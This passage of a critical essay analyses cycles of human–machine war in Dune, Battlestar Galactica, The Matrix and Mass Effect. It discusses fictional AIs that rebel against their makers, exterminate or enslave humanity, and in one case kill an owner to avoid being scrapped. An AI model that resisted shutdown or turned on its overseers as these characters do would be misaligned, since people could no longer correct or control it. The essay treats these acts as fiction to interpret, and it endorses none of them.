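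This is close to what the Reverend Mother tells Paul, but the remedy is the opposite of the Jihad's. If the danger is that other people will own and understand the machines, one answer is to ban them. Another is to teach everybody to program, which is the answer Herbert chose for his readers.

Herbert's dismissal of a computer takeover is good evidence of what he meant by the Jihad. It is weak evidence about computers themselves, because in those passages he asserts his view more than he argues for it, and he had the home computers of 1980 in mind. He also used the idea in his own novels. In *Destination: Void* (1966), the crew of a starship build a conscious computer to save themselves, and it demands that they worship it. In *God Emperor of Dune*, published a year after the computer book, self-improving machines could end the human race.

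### What replaced the machines

The Reverend Mother tells Paul that the Great Revolt "took away a crutch" and "forced human minds to develop." Kennedy observes that a history of suspicion towards technology makes orders of enhanced humans seem necessary and natural.

Mentats took over calculation and analysis. In *Dune* the Mentat Piter de Vries tells his employer, Baron Harkonnen, that the Baron himself could outperform the old computers, though Piter has an obvious interest in saying so. The Spacing Guild took over navigation. Its navigators use a drug, the spice melange, to see a little way into the future and pick a safe course. The Bene Gesserit worked on politics and heredity, breeding noble families over many generations to produce a man with far greater foresight.

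In *Dune Messiah*, the old prejudice against computers also affects how people see Mentats, the humans who replaced them. Herbert also describes an official who piously repeats the commandment that nobody may build a machine in the image of a man's mind, but who keeps the machine-attitude himself, showing by everything he does that he prefers statistics to individuals. In the same novel, a Reverend Mother is horrified by a proposal for producing an heir, even though her order has arranged pregnancies for its own purposes for centuries. She thinks the proposal violates the Jihad's teaching because it would treat people like breeding animals.

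Aldemir and Ataseven argue from evidence like this that the ban moved computation from machines into human bodies and left the machine's way of thinking intact. In their words, "The cage changes materials, but the cage still exists." The argument fits the official very well but the Mentats less well, since a Mentat can grieve or change sides, and Alia longs for a machine because her Mentat husband is not one.

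Feudal rule is harder to blame on the ban, because noble houses, unlike the Guild, existed before the Jihad. Another critic, David Miller, credits the Jihad with creating the major structures of the empire, including the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses. DiTommaso corrects him using Herbert's appendix, where the Landsraad already has a record of meetings going back two thousand years shortly after the Jihad. The Jihad could still have strengthened the nobles' position by making elite human training so valuable.

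According to *Frank Herbert* (O'Reilly, 1981), Herbert also had a more general explanation for feudalism, which was that people naturally fall into it because some lead and the rest surrender responsibility for their own decisions. Paul's father, Duke Leto, is brave and generous, and his men adore him, but he uses them for his own purposes. Later the desert people of the planet Arrakis follow Paul into a holy war because they long for someone with the answers they lack. In both cases people hand their thinking to a leader, which no law in the empire forbids, as they once handed it to machines.

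The ban also left the empire dependent on spice, which comes only from Arrakis. The navigators cannot work without it, the Bene Gesserit need it to make Reverend Mothers, and the rich take it to prolong their lives. Heavy users die if they stop. Aldemir and Ataseven compare spice to the fuel supply for a civilisation's biological computers, which makes it a single point of failure. Paul sees this, threatens to destroy the spice, and takes the throne because the Guild dares not test him. Anyone with the knowledge could build the machines that civilisation once depended on, but nobody can manufacture spice, and one army can hold the planet it comes from.

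### The machine makers of Ix

The purge was never complete. According to *Dune Messiah*, it wiped thinking machines from "most of the universe", and the glossary to *Dune* mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped its worst effects and still lead in machine culture. For a long time the Ixians sell devices that are legal, or nearly so.

In *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto II is the chief enforcer of the ban on thinking machines, but he is also a customer of the Ixians, who build machines. He has merged with sandworm larvae, and over the centuries his body has become a worm weighing nearly five tons, which he moves about on an Ixian cart. He keeps his journals in a hidden Ixian room that emits no detectable radiation, where an Ixian device prints his thoughts directly. Touponce notes that Leto no longer strictly enforces the ban and has forbidden the training of Mentats. Leto has therefore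 also restricted the human skill that had made the ban bearable.

His subjects feel the taboo more strongly than he does. Nayla, a devoted servant who spies on a group of rebels for him, reports through an Ixian computer. Using it makes her uneasy, but she obeys because her god wants her to. The ban survives mainly as a feeling among people with little power, while he decides which exceptions to make.

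The Ixians are also working on a machine to replace the Guild's navigators, with secret backing from the Guild and the Bene Gesserit. Leto knows about the project and lets the Ixians continue as long as they send him daily reports. The rebel leader, Siona Atreides, considers it a fraud. In the later novels, however, such machines work, and the Guild loses its monopoly. Around the same time, the Tleilaxu, a secretive people who specialise in biological engineering, learn to grow spice in tanks. These changes remove two of the main supports of the order that followed the Jihad, and no crusade forms to restore them.

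*Dune notes* points out that the Bene Gesserit and the Tleilaxu still keep the ban on thinking machines, even though both understand how religions manipulate people and both would gain a great deal from the machines. It finds no explanation except an irrational habit left over from the Jihad, and the novels do not supply a better one. This may be plausible psychology, but it means the ban depends on people not examining their reasons too closely.

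### The Golden Path

In *Dune*, an assassin tries to kill Paul with a hunter-seeker, a small floating weapon that a human operator must steer from nearby. In *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto describes a version the Ixians once considered making, with a machine mind in place of the operator. These machines would have improved themselves while they sought out living things and reduced them to inorganic matter. They would eventually have broken down, as all machines do, but by then nothing would have been left alive.

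Siona, who is both a product of Leto's long breeding programme and his enemy, sees what this would mean in a vision after he takes her into the desert and gives her spice essence. The last humans hide in burrows, amid the smell of blood, and listen to the machines come nearer. She sees no escape anywhere. The Golden Path is Leto's name for his plan to prevent this future and others that end in extinction.

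Some readers have doubted that the hunting machines are central to the plan, but *Dune notes* considers the text clear and compares them to Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, automated warships that destroy life wherever they find it. Herbert did write about machines exterminating humanity, but he put them in a possible future, and they are weapons that people would build. But once the machines can improve themselves and need no operator, killing or deposing those people would no longer help, and "other men with machines" no longer adequately describes the danger.

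A stricter ban would have to succeed on every planet for as long as humanity lasted, because someone would have to build the hunters only once, and Ix had already survived the greatest purge in history. Leto therefore tries to make sure that humanity could survive even if someone did build them. He tells a clone of Duncan Idaho who wants to run away that humankind resembles "a single-celled creature, bound together by a dangerous glue". People have settled more and more planets, but anyone who leaves can still be followed and found. They also share one ruler, one transport company and one drug, so whoever controls any of these can reach everybody.

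Leto begins the Golden Path by making this dependence unbearable. He turns Arrakis green, which kills the sandworms, and keeps the only large stock of spice, which he grants as a reward and withholds as a punishment. For more than three thousand years he imposes peace and keeps most people at home. He wants them to hate it so much that, once he is gone, they will scatter and never again let a single power rule them all. He tells one of his followers that their descendants will feel thoughts in their bellies. He hopes that a deep enough aversion to central rule will last longer than a written commandment, which can lose its meaning over ten thousand years.

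Meanwhile he breeds people who are hard to find, because in Herbert's universe an oracle, or a machine with an oracle's abilities, could locate any fugitive. Siona, the breeding programme's first success, can vanish from an oracle's view, and her descendants inherit the trait. *Dune notes* addresses an apparent inconsistency. Siona should not have been able to see the hunted people in her vision, since many of them would be her descendants and so hidden from foresight. The explanation is that the vision shows what would have happened without the Golden Path, and in that future she and her line do not exist.

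The last step is Leto's death. Siona believes what she saw in the desert but still arranges to kill him, as he expected and to some extent intended. The empire breaks up, spice runs short, and huge numbers of people leave for unknown space, an exodus later called the Scattering. They travel in no-ships, which hide their passengers from both foresight and instruments, and machines help them navigate without the Guild. Ix might have built the hunters, but it also supplied much of the technology for escaping them, which may be why Leto never closed it down.

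In an interview that Touponce quotes, Herbert said that any finite period, even 900 billion years, is a "blip against infinity", so anyone who cares about human survival should leave the time horizon open. For him the Golden Path was this open-ended sense of time, and humanity survives for as long as it lasts. This is an odd defence of Leto, who spent 3,500 years closing off other people's choices. Touponce expects readers to find Leto's decision morally troubling, and emphasises that he creates his future rather than predicting it. That makes his justification hard to check, because the extinction he claims to have prevented appears only in visions, and a tyrant has good reason to insist that the alternative was worse. The best evidence in his favour is that Siona, who hates him, sees the extinction too.

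The reasoning also depends on Herbert's setting, where space is unlimited, ships can cross it very quickly, and no pursuer could search all of it. A self-improving hunter could presumably steal the same ships, so Leto's plan cannot guarantee the safety of any particular group. It relies on there being too many groups, too far apart, for a single disaster to reach them all.

In Herbert's last two Dune novels, *Heretics of Dune* (1984) and *Chapterhouse: Dune*, it has worked in this sense. Nobody can count the places where people now live. But some who left have come back as conquerors, the Honored Matres, who enslave men through sex and burn the surface of Arrakis to glass. The Bene Gesserit survive partly by scattering again.

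## Why does the war keep happening in Battlestar Galactica, and does the ending stop it?

Leto II wanted humanity to scatter so widely that no single disaster could reach everyone. In *Battlestar Galactica*, people live on only twelve planets, and one surprise attack by machines called Cylons devastates them all. In Glen A. Larson's original 1978 series, reptilian aliens built the Cylons and then died out. Ronald D. Moore and David Eick remade the story as a miniseries in 2003 and then a series that ran until 2009. In their version, humans built the Cylons and used them as slaves.

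The change gave the enemy a grievance. In *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, Eick said that a merely bloodthirsty enemy seemed dated, and that a long series needed antagonists whose point of view had some legitimacy. The Cylons would believe it was their time to take over from humanity. Eick compared the premise to *Planet of the Apes*, with the humans as the apes, a less evolved species that refuses to go away.

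### From Kobol to our Earth

The episodes reveal the Cylons' history out of order, and for most of the series neither side knows all of it. It begins more than four thousand years before the attack, on a planet called Kobol, where humans lived in twelve tribes and, according to their scripture, alongside gods. They built Cylons, which started as machines and developed human form. These Cylons became a thirteenth tribe and left for a planet called Earth, which is not ours. They brought resurrection technology, which copies a dying Cylon's memories into a new body. Later they became able to have children and no longer needed the technology.

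The thirteenth tribe then built mechanical servants of its own, and about two thousand years before the main story a nuclear war turned its planet into a radioactive ruin. Five of its people, the Final Five, survived because they had reinvented resurrection. They set out to find the human tribes and warn them to treat any artificial beings well and keep them close. Their ship could not travel faster than light, so the voyage took two thousand years, although far less time passed on board.

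Meanwhile the human tribes had also left Kobol and settled the Twelve Colonies. They had forgotten about the first Cylons and built new ones for hard labour and war. When the Five arrived, these Cylons were already in revolt. They were also experimenting on humans, trying without success to give themselves bodies of flesh. The Five offered them humanlike bodies and resurrection if they would stop fighting. The Colonies knew nothing about this bargain and saw only that the Cylons agreed to an armistice, disappeared, and stayed silent for forty years.

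During those years the Five created eight humanlike models, each with many copies that share a basic character but grow into different individuals. The first model, whom the humans know as Cavil, destroyed another model out of jealousy and then turned on his makers. He killed the Five, revived them with false memories, and sent them to live in the Colonies so that they would see humans up close and have "grandstand seats to a holocaust".

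Forty years after the armistice, the Cylons attacked all twelve planets with nuclear weapons. About 50,000 people escaped in ships that gathered around *Galactica*, an ageing warship under Commander William Adama. Laura Roslin, an education secretary, had become president because everyone ahead of her in the line of succession was dead. Adama wanted to stay and fight, but Roslin told him that they needed to run and start having babies.

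She won the argument, and the fleet went looking for the Earth described in its scripture. It found the thirteenth tribe's planet in ruins. Later the survivors, together with some Cylons who had broken with Cavil, reached another planet, which turns out to be our Earth about 150,000 years ago. Adama named it Earth after the planet they had been looking for.

Moore and Annika Elstermann explain the destruction of the first Earth differently. Elstermann describes a slave revolt by mechanical servants against the humanlike Cylons who had built them. Moore told Cass, in *Battlestar Galactica*, that the thirteenth tribe "essentially destroyed themselves" in fighting among Cylons, because even these rebels had enough humanity in them to do so. Both could be describing the same war, since the servants were Cylons too. But if mistreatment caused the revolt, a kinder society might have survived, whereas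 if the Cylons inherited a self-destructive streak from their makers, kindness might not have been enough. Elstermann's version better fits what appears on screen, because the fleet finds mechanical remains among the ruins, and the Five, who were there, draw from the war a warning about how to treat machines.

### What starts each round

The Five's warning covers slavery, the first cause of the wars. Moore and Eick's Cylons can suffer and resent it, and Elstermann identifies revenge for their enslavement as the motive for the attack on the Colonies. Cavil was never a slave himself, because the Five created him after the armistice. He is avenging the metal Cylons, whom he regards as his ancestors. Yet within forty years, he and the other humanlike Cylons have enslaved their own metal soldiers, the Centurions, despite knowing what slavery did to their ancestors. They fit the Centurions with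 devices that limit independent thought. In the fourth season, a Cylon of model Six removes these devices, and the Centurions open fire on Cavil's faction, starting a civil war among the Cylons.

After the first attack, fear of retaliation keeps the war going. When the scientist Gaius Baltar suggests ending it peacefully, a Cylon answers, "They will never forgive us for what we did to the Twelve Colonies". If that is true, the Cylons can be safe only if they kill every survivor, and each killing gives the remaining humans more reason not to forgive them. The humans reason the same way. In the third season, Roslin considers wiping out the Cylons. Moore told Solove and colleagues that Roslin has to believe the Cylons are only machines to contemplate this, while Adama hesitates but cannot say why.

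Even an alliance does not end the humans' fear of the Cylons. By the fourth season the rebel Cylons are offering the fleet better engines, and the civilian representatives vote eleven to one that no Cylon may board a ship without the permission of its people. In the episode "The Oath", part of *Galactica*'s crew mutinies over the upgrade. Felix Gaeta, who leads the mutiny, is furious that he has to take orders from a Cylon and that Adama would let a machine network the ship. One Cylon prisoner thinks the deeper fear is about children. Humans expected the Cylons to die out after losing resurrection, but they may be able to survive by having babies. Roslin broadcasts a plea to the fleet, saying that their former enemies may be their last hope. The mutineers lose, but only after people who had fought side by side for four years have shot one another.

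Another explanation is the hostility of children towards their parents. The Cylons call themselves humanity's children, and Elstermann compares them to the sons in Sigmund Freud's *Totem and Taboo* (1913), who kill their father because they hate his power and also want to be like him. The Cylons spend years trying to acquire human bodies, then use them to infiltrate and destroy the humans. One of them, Leoben, tells the pilot Kara Thrace that parents have to die before their children can reach their full potential. Elstermann points out that events in the series rarely support this claim. The Cylons who make peace with humans survive, and Cavil, who killed his makers, later kills himself.

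The family comparison also makes it easy to shift blame. When the Five learn what they did, Tory Foster argues that humans on Kobol made the first Cylons, so "it's always them". Saul Tigh, one of the Five and Adama's second-in-command, replies that if you go back far enough, "some germ gets blamed for splitting in two". He thinks the Five share the guilt. Elstermann sees his answer as liberating, because people who accept responsibility no longer have to wait for their makers to put things right.

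The last cause is forgetting. The colonists know from their scripture that all this has happened before, but not what "this" was, so the warning can't help anyone decide whether to build a robot. Elstermann compares them to Freud's patients, who re-enact what they cannot remember. The Five had crossed space for two thousand years to tell people about the earlier war, but Cavil deliberately erased their memories of it.

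Forgetting can explain why the Colonies built Cylons again, but not why the Cylons attacked, since Cavil remembers his ancestors' slavery and is preoccupied with it. A society that kept better records would know the danger of enslaving machines, but its machines would also have a record of what it had done to them.

### Machines as people

In the final episode, a character refers to the time since the Cylons among them discovered who they are, then corrects "who" to "what". Cultural Learnings' *Series Finale* (2009) traces the question of whether a Cylon is a "who" or a "what" back to Sharon "Boomer" Valerii, introduced at the start as a likeable young pilot on *Galactica*. She is a Cylon, a model Eight, but does not know it. Her programming eventually makes her shoot Adama, who survives. Another Eight, later known as Athena, falls in love with a human officer, Karl "Helo" Agathon, has a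 daughter with him and joins the crew. Athena looks identical to Boomer and has some of her memories, but the two end up on opposite sides.

Adama's acceptance of Athena matters because he had insisted on a firm line between humans and Cylons. Moore said Adama spent much of a year visiting her cell, at first because he had time on his hands and could not work out what she was. He confided in her, listened to her, and at some point stopped thinking of her as a machine. Most of this happens off screen, which Moore admitted was "a bit of a cheat". Moore thought Adama would still have been reluctant to extend the same status to Cylons in general, because that would have challenged his belief that the war was right.

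The Sixes are harder to like. In the miniseries one of them, later known as Caprica-Six, is fascinated by a human baby and kills it, apparently by accident. She is having an affair with Baltar to get into the Colonies' defence computers, but she keeps asking whether he loves her. The Sixes believe in one God, while most humans worship many. Moore explained that the Cylons agreed on everything at first, then the models disagreed with each other, and finally Cylons of the same model disagreed among themselves. Caprica-Six and Boomer were among the first to question the war, and the Sixes and Eights persuaded a majority to try living with humans.

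The Cylons announced that they regretted the attack and would leave humanity alone, and the humans settled on a planet they named New Caprica. A year later a Cylon army occupied the planet and ruled the 39,192 people there. In his Strange Horizons review of the second season, Dan Hartland mocks the Cylons for going through three plans in ninety minutes, when viewers had read in the opening titles every week that they had one. The writers were certainly improvising, but the occupation makes sense as the work of people who feel sorry for what they did but have not thought to ask their victims what they want.

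Cavil does not want to be human. In the fourth season he shouts at Ellen Tigh, one of the Five, that he wants to see gamma rays, hear X-rays and smell dark matter. He complains that he has to squeeze complicated ideas into spoken language and reach for things with "prehensile paws" because his makers thought God wanted him that way. Elstermann finds the speech disingenuous, because a longing to feel and experience more is very human and the metal Cylons never show it. That proves little, since the metal Cylons never speak. Her stronger point is that hunting humans across space does nothing to make Cavil more like a machine.

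Cavil's speech is a problem for the idea that slavery explains everything. The Five followed their own advice with him. They loved him, gave him an effectively immortal body and did not make him work, but he rebelled anyway because they had decided what he would be before he existed and could have a say. Anyone who makes a mind has to make decisions like this for it. Treating the resulting person well may make rebellion less likely, but Cavil's example suggests that good treatment cannot rule it out.

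Some viewers thought the series was too generous to the Cylons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cylon Politics and Religion* objects that it is hard to take their moral claims seriously after they have exterminated tens of billions of innocent people. Hartland similarly objects to treating the two sides as morally equivalent. Both are right that nothing the Colonies did to the Cylons could justify the attack. But the Cylons can still be people. In fact, they can only be guilty of genocide if they are more than machines, since nobody holds a bomb responsible for an explosion. For the same reason, they can regret what they did, and the humans can make peace with them.

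Hera, the daughter of Athena and Helo, represents that peace. Cavil wants to dissect her, hoping to learn how Cylons can reproduce now that resurrection is gone. The humans want her back, at first simply because she is a child and her parents love her.

### The failed truce

In the finale, "Daybreak", Cavil is holding Hera at his base, the Colony, which orbits near a black hole. Adama takes *Galactica* there with a volunteer crew that includes the rebel Cylons and their Centurions, who wear a red stripe so that the humans won't shoot them. He rams the ship into the base. Boomer, who had kidnapped Hera for Cavil, changes her mind and hands the girl to Athena, who then shoots Boomer. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Daybreak, Part II*, Cavil then gets into *Galactica*'s control room, grabs Hera and threatens to leave with her.

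Baltar talks Cavil out of it. For four years Baltar has been seeing a woman nobody else can see, who looks like Caprica-Six and claims to be an angel. He tells Cavil that some force has guided both peoples and does not take sides. He says good and evil are human inventions, so breaking the cycle of death, rebirth and escape is "in our hands only" and requires people to "live in hope, not fear". The speech also contains a practical proposal, since, as Elstermann observes, the humans might stop shooting back if the Cylons stop attacking.

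Cavil asks how he can know that this force means well, and Baltar admits that he doesn't know. Tigh then makes a more concrete offer: the secret of resurrection in exchange for Hera and a permanent peace. Cavil accepts and lets Hera go. He and Adama order their forces to stop fighting, and the war is over for a few minutes.

Each of the Five knows only part of the secret, so they have to join their minds, which means sharing their memories. Tory nervously asks the others to agree in advance that everyone makes mistakes. Galen Tyrol then sees that she murdered his wife, Cally, who had found out that they were Cylons. He pulls out of the link and strangles Tory. The transfer stops, and Cavil's followers start shooting because they believe the humans have tricked them. Everyone on Cavil's side in the room soon dies, including Cavil, who shoots himself. Moore had planned to have Tigh throw Cavil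 off a balcony, but Dean Stockwell, who played Cavil, suggested the suicide instead.

The truce fails for believable reasons. Tyrol is avenging Cally's murder and isn't thinking about the treaty, while the Cylons, who can't know about the murder, assume the humans have betrayed them. A more careful negotiator might have prevented this. Roz Kaveney, reviewing the finale in *Strange Horizons*, also asks why nobody made the offer by radio before the battle. That would have spared many lives, although Cavil might have been less willing to bargain when he thought he was winning.

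An accident, or a miracle, ends the fighting. Debris has killed the crew of a small ship armed with nuclear missiles. When a rock knocks the ship, a dead pilot's hand falls on the controls, and the missiles fire and hit the Colony. The finished episode leaves it unclear whether the Colony survives, but Moore told Cass that he meant it to fall into the black hole and everyone aboard to die. Cavil's faction therefore disappears without ever learning to live with humans, and the Cylons who go on to share a planet with humanity had already changed sides.

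*Galactica* has to escape before the black hole pulls it in too. Kara Thrace, who died earlier in the series and mysteriously returned, turns the notes of a song into numbers and enters them as jump coordinates. The jump takes the ship to our Earth, but the strain damages its structure so badly that it can never jump again.

### "We break the cycle"

When the rest of the fleet arrives, its new president, Romo Lampkin, starts planning a city. Lee Adama, the commander's son, objects: "No city. Not this time." He wants the survivors to spread out and live simply among the early humans who already inhabit the planet, teaching them language but withholding the ships, weapons and other technology, because "our brains have always outraced our hearts". To Lampkin's surprise, people like the idea. Admiral Adama divides the remaining supplies among groups bound for different continents. Samuel Anders,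 one of the Five, whose injured brain is now wired into *Galactica*, flies the empty fleet into the sun.

The rebel Cylons give their ship to the Centurions and set them free. Lampkin worries that the Centurions might return in a few hundred years and start another holocaust. Ellen Tigh agrees that this is a risk, but she thinks the cycle of killing has ended, and Adama sides with her. This decision gets much less attention than the fleet's last flight, but it is the only measure in the finale aimed directly at slavery, which the Five had crossed space to warn about. It depends entirely on trust, because the settlers couldn't defend themselves if the Centurions attacked. The Centurions leave, and the series never mentions them again.

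The story then skips ahead 150,000 years to New York. Scientists have found the bones of a young woman, Hera, and identified her as an ancestor of everyone alive. Two figures who look like Baltar and Six then have the conversation in which she bases her hope on the law of averages. She also mentions God's plan, and he reminds her that "it doesn't like that name".

Moore did not want to settle the question. In *See You On the Other Side* (2009), a collection of interviews from the week of the finale, an interviewer asks him whether modern people are already repeating the cycle. "The cycle can still be broken", he answers, but he says the ending leaves open whether anyone will break it, and he doesn't think there is an answer. He compares this to how the series raised terrorism and the war in Iraq without claiming to solve them. Karen Meisner, whose review appeared alongside Kaveney's, notes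 that a few more lines emphasising human agency were cut from the last scene.

Moore's answer is reasonable for the people in the epilogue, whose future the writers never decided, but it doesn't quite work for the settlers. Lee proposed a specific way to break the cycle, and viewers can judge it by what it left his descendants.

### What the settlers threw away

Lee's plan adds to the forgetting, and to Elstermann it also seems like the opposite of what Tigh did when he took responsibility for his share of the guilt. She argues that people who live purely in the present have no account of their past from which to imagine a different future. She suggests that the fleet, which had plenty of mystics and religious leaders, could have used a few historians.

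Brad Templeton is much angrier. In *Battlestar's "Daybreak"*, he calls the finale the worst ending in the history of on-screen science fiction, by which he means the most disappointing, because he had thought so highly of the series. He doubts that the survivors would have agreed to Lee's plan. The fleet had shown almost no sign of a movement against technology, and the old and the ill would have objected to sending the hospitals into the sun. Kaveney agrees, and expects the settlers to live "short unhappy lives in the cold".

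His more serious complaint is about the moral of the story. The lesson for viewers may be that people must think hard before they build and enslave artificial minds, but the settlers had learnt that through terrible losses and passed none of it on. Lee promised to give the natives the best part of his people, but according to Templeton, "All they gave us was some DNA." The settlers arrived 150,000 years ago, about 100,000 years before the first good evidence of much that people now associate with human culture, so whatever they taught must have died out.

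Templeton blames this partly on a scientific mistake. Mitochondrial Eve is the woman from whom everyone alive today descends through an unbroken line of mothers. She probably lived around 150,000 years ago. The dialogue in the New York scene wrongly describes her as humanity's most recent common ancestor, who by Templeton's reckoning lived perhaps 140,000 years later. Moore wanted Hera to be the mother of everyone, so he made her Mitochondrial Eve and used Eve's date. An advanced civilisation that arrived that early would have to vanish without trace, so the story had to get rid of the fleet. Templeton suggests that if the ships had arrived 50,000 years ago, the settlers could have left inventions behind, along with legends about robot slaves.

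Templeton is guessing about how the writers reached their decision, but he is right about its effect. Moore's explanation makes it look stranger that people forgot enslaved machines may rebel, because other parts of Colonial culture survived for 150,000 years. He told Cass that many familiar things in the series, including its clothes and slang, belonged to the Colonies first and reached us through a collective unconscious. So did Bob Dylan's "All Along the Watchtower", the song that gave Kara her coordinates.

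Templeton reports that the writers considered leaving *Galactica* buried on Earth and ending with its discovery in Central America. They rejected the idea because it would too obviously have set the story in a world other than ours. That ending would have left people some evidence, a wrecked warship to study before they built their own Cylons, much as the Erewhonians had their museum.

Templeton's other objection is that God does too much. For the jump to Earth to work, Anders has to write the song two thousand years earlier, Kara has to learn it as a child, Hera has to write down its notes, and all of them have to reach the same place at the right moment. Almost any change would have prevented the jump, so Templeton concludes that the characters were carrying out a plan and never really made their own decisions.

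Gizmodo's *As Battlestar Ends, God Is In the Details* offers a gentler reading, in which the angels and their master could be meddling but kindly aliens who guide people without controlling them. Moore says only that fate and free will somehow interact. But whether the guide is a god or an alien makes little difference to whether people can break the cycle themselves. Baltar says it is up to them, yet the truce they negotiate collapses within minutes, and they escape using coordinates somebody else gave them. Even Meisner, who likes the ending, is troubled by the suggestion that people cannot get out of their own messes without a miracle.

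### The best defence of the ending

Meisner calls the decision to follow Lee's plan "perfectly boneheaded and idealistic" and in keeping with the people who make it, without claiming that the plan would work. These people have spent years packed into decaying ships under near-military rule, eating algae and buying medicine on the black market. When they are offered open skies and good land, they leap at the chance to go off on their own. On this reading, the writers were showing what exhausted people might do, not recommending it.

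She also thinks that critics focus on the wrong decision, and that the important one is to live in small groups across the planet rather than build a capital. Having seen a war for dominance destroy their worlds, the survivors decide not to rebuild the kind of society that fought it. They keep their remaining supplies and give up mainly their ships. They also intend to mix with the people already there rather than rule them, although she notes that their plan to teach the natives their own language is slightly colonial. Geoff Ryman, whom Elstermann cites, is harsher, and objects to how casually the settlers claim land where other people already live.

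This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody would behave this way, but a weaker one to Templeton's complaint about the lost lesson. Meisner herself calls the ending happy but also cynical, because viewers know that the new beginning will lead back to where the characters started. She admires the attempt to break old patterns, and she thinks neither technology nor giving it up would have solved the problem.

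Battlestar Wiki defends the settlers on more practical grounds. About two thousand years passed between the war on the first Earth and the attack on the Colonies, while 150,000 years pass after Lee's decision without another Cylon. A peace that long would count as a success by most standards, even if it eventually ended. But it lasted because nobody on Earth could build a robot, and along with that ability the settlers lost nearly everything else they knew, including how to treat the diseases that must have killed many of them.

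Hera is the strongest point in the ending's favour. Moore points out that if everyone alive descends from her, then everyone descends from both humans and Cylons. Gizmodo concludes that humanity had to join the Cylons, who had nearly destroyed it, in order to survive. Templeton doubts that the two groups would have got on, given the genocide and the Cylons' superior strength, and he may be right about the first generations. But over a long enough time, intermarriage removes most of what had kept the war going, because once everyone belongs to both sides, nobody can take revenge on the other side or fear its revenge.

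It works only for that war, though. The rebel Cylons could marry humans because the Five had given them human bodies and some had already decided to stop fighting. A new kind of machine would start again as someone's property, with no relatives on the other side and no memory of Hera. The people in the New York epilogue are all descended from Cylons, yet a television in a shop window is showing the latest robots.

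## Which other stories repeat the pattern, and how common is it?

Unlike anyone in *Battlestar Galactica*, the machines in *The Matrix* deliberately make the war recur, because a small war now and then keeps the rest of humanity under control. The first film (1999), written and directed by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, follows Neo, a programmer who learns that he has spent his life in a simulation. Machines run it to occupy the minds of people whose bodies they use as a source of power. A few people live free in Zion, a city deep underground. Morpheus, who frees Neo, doesn't know which side started the war, only that humans darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power.

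The Wachowskis told the history behind *The Matrix* in "The Second Renaissance", a two-part story in the animated anthology *The Animatrix* (2003). A household robot kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The authorities destroy it and order all robots like it destroyed. Robots and human sympathisers march in protest, and crowds and soldiers attack them. The surviving robots found a country, Zero One, whose products are so good that human economies begin to fail. Zero One asks to join the United Nations and is refused. Human governments blockade it, then bomb it with nuclear weapons, which harm machines much less than people. The machines fight back and win.

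In *The Second Renaissance*, a purge causes an uprising, as the quarians' attempt to shut down the geth does in *Mass Effect*. The story is presented as a file from Zion's archives, which is hard to reconcile with Morpheus not knowing who started the war. A suspicious viewer might also wonder who wrote the file, since Neo learns that the machines have destroyed Zion several times and had it rebuilt.

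In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo meets the Architect, the program that designed the simulation. The Architect says that the first version was perfect but failed, as did a second modelled on the uglier parts of human history. Nearly everyone accepted a later version that offered them a choice, though most were barely aware of choosing. A small minority still rejected it, and left alone they would eventually have crashed the system. The machines therefore let these people escape and build Zion, and wait for one person with unusual powers to emerge. Then they destroy the city, and that person restarts the simulation and picks 23 people to found Zion again.

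Neo is the sixth such person. If he refuses, everyone connected to the Matrix will die, and with Zion gone, humanity will be extinct. His predecessors took the deal out of a general attachment to humanity. Neo refuses it to save Trinity, the woman he loves, betting that the machines need people too much to let them all die.

He never has to find out whether he was right, because the machines can't stop Smith, a program that used to police the simulation. Smith has learnt to copy himself over everyone in it and will soon threaten the machines' own city. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) Neo offers to stop him in return for peace. Neo lets Smith overwrite him, which gives the machines a way to delete every copy of Smith, and apparently dies. The machines withdraw from Zion, and the Architect promises that anyone who wants to leave the Matrix may go. When he asks how long the peace will last,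 the Oracle, another program, tells him "as long as it can".

The truce stops the planned destruction of Zion but leaves the machines dependent on human bodies for power, and everyone who leaves the Matrix reduces the supply. *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) is set about sixty years later. The machines have run short of power and fought one another, and Zion has fallen. Some machines sided with the humans, and both now live in a new city, Io, where they grow strawberries together. The other machines have rebuilt Neo and Trinity and are holding them captive inside a new Matrix. The two escape and tell the program in charge that they intend to remake its world, but most of humanity is still inside it.

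In the new simulation of *The Matrix Resurrections*, Neo is a game designer whose company has to make a sequel because its owner, Warner Bros, wants one. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) quotes his business partner's remark that people are "still telling the same stories we've always told". The remark is a joke about the film itself, in which the war had to return because the earlier films had made money, not because of anything to do with machines.

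### Mass Effect and the theory of inevitable rebellion

The machines in the *Mass Effect* games (2007–2012) repeat the war to prevent something they consider worse. About every 50,000 years the Reapers, a fleet of conscious starships, harvest all the species in the galaxy that have mastered space travel and spare the rest. They leave behind a network of devices for fast interstellar travel and a vast space station, the Citadel, which looks like an ideal capital. Each new civilisation finds them and bases its government on the Citadel, where the Reapers plan to arrive.

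A few scientists from the last species to die, the Protheans, survived in hiding and sabotaged the signal that opens the Citadel to the Reapers, so the next invasion begins late. The Protheans also left warning beacons, one of which Shepard finds. Unlike the scripture in *Battlestar Galactica*, their warning includes practical information about the trap.

In the third game Shepard meets the Catalyst, the intelligence that controls the Reapers, which says that "The created will always rebel against their creators." It believes that advanced species always build thinking machines, and that these machines would eventually wipe out all organic life. It claims to keep life going by harvesting advanced species before that happens and preserving what it can of them inside new Reapers.

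The expansion *Leviathan* (2012) explains where the theory came from. The Leviathans, an ancient species, ruled other species through mind control and took tribute from them. The subject species kept building machines that destroyed their makers, which interrupted the tribute, so the Leviathans built an intelligence, the Catalyst, to solve the problem. It decided that the Leviathans were part of the problem and harvested them first. The Catalyst can therefore cite itself as a creation that turned on its creators, although its orders came from slave owners who wanted to protect their tribute.

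The geth are the best evidence against the theory. After defeating the quarians, they let the survivors escape because they could not predict the consequences of wiping out a species. They then kept to themselves for about three centuries. Most of the geth Shepard fights in the first game belong to a minority that has joined the Reapers. In the third game, the quarians attack to retake their home planet, Rannoch, and the geth, facing destruction, accept the Reapers' help. A dying Reaper tells Shepard that this battle shows there is no hope of coexistence.

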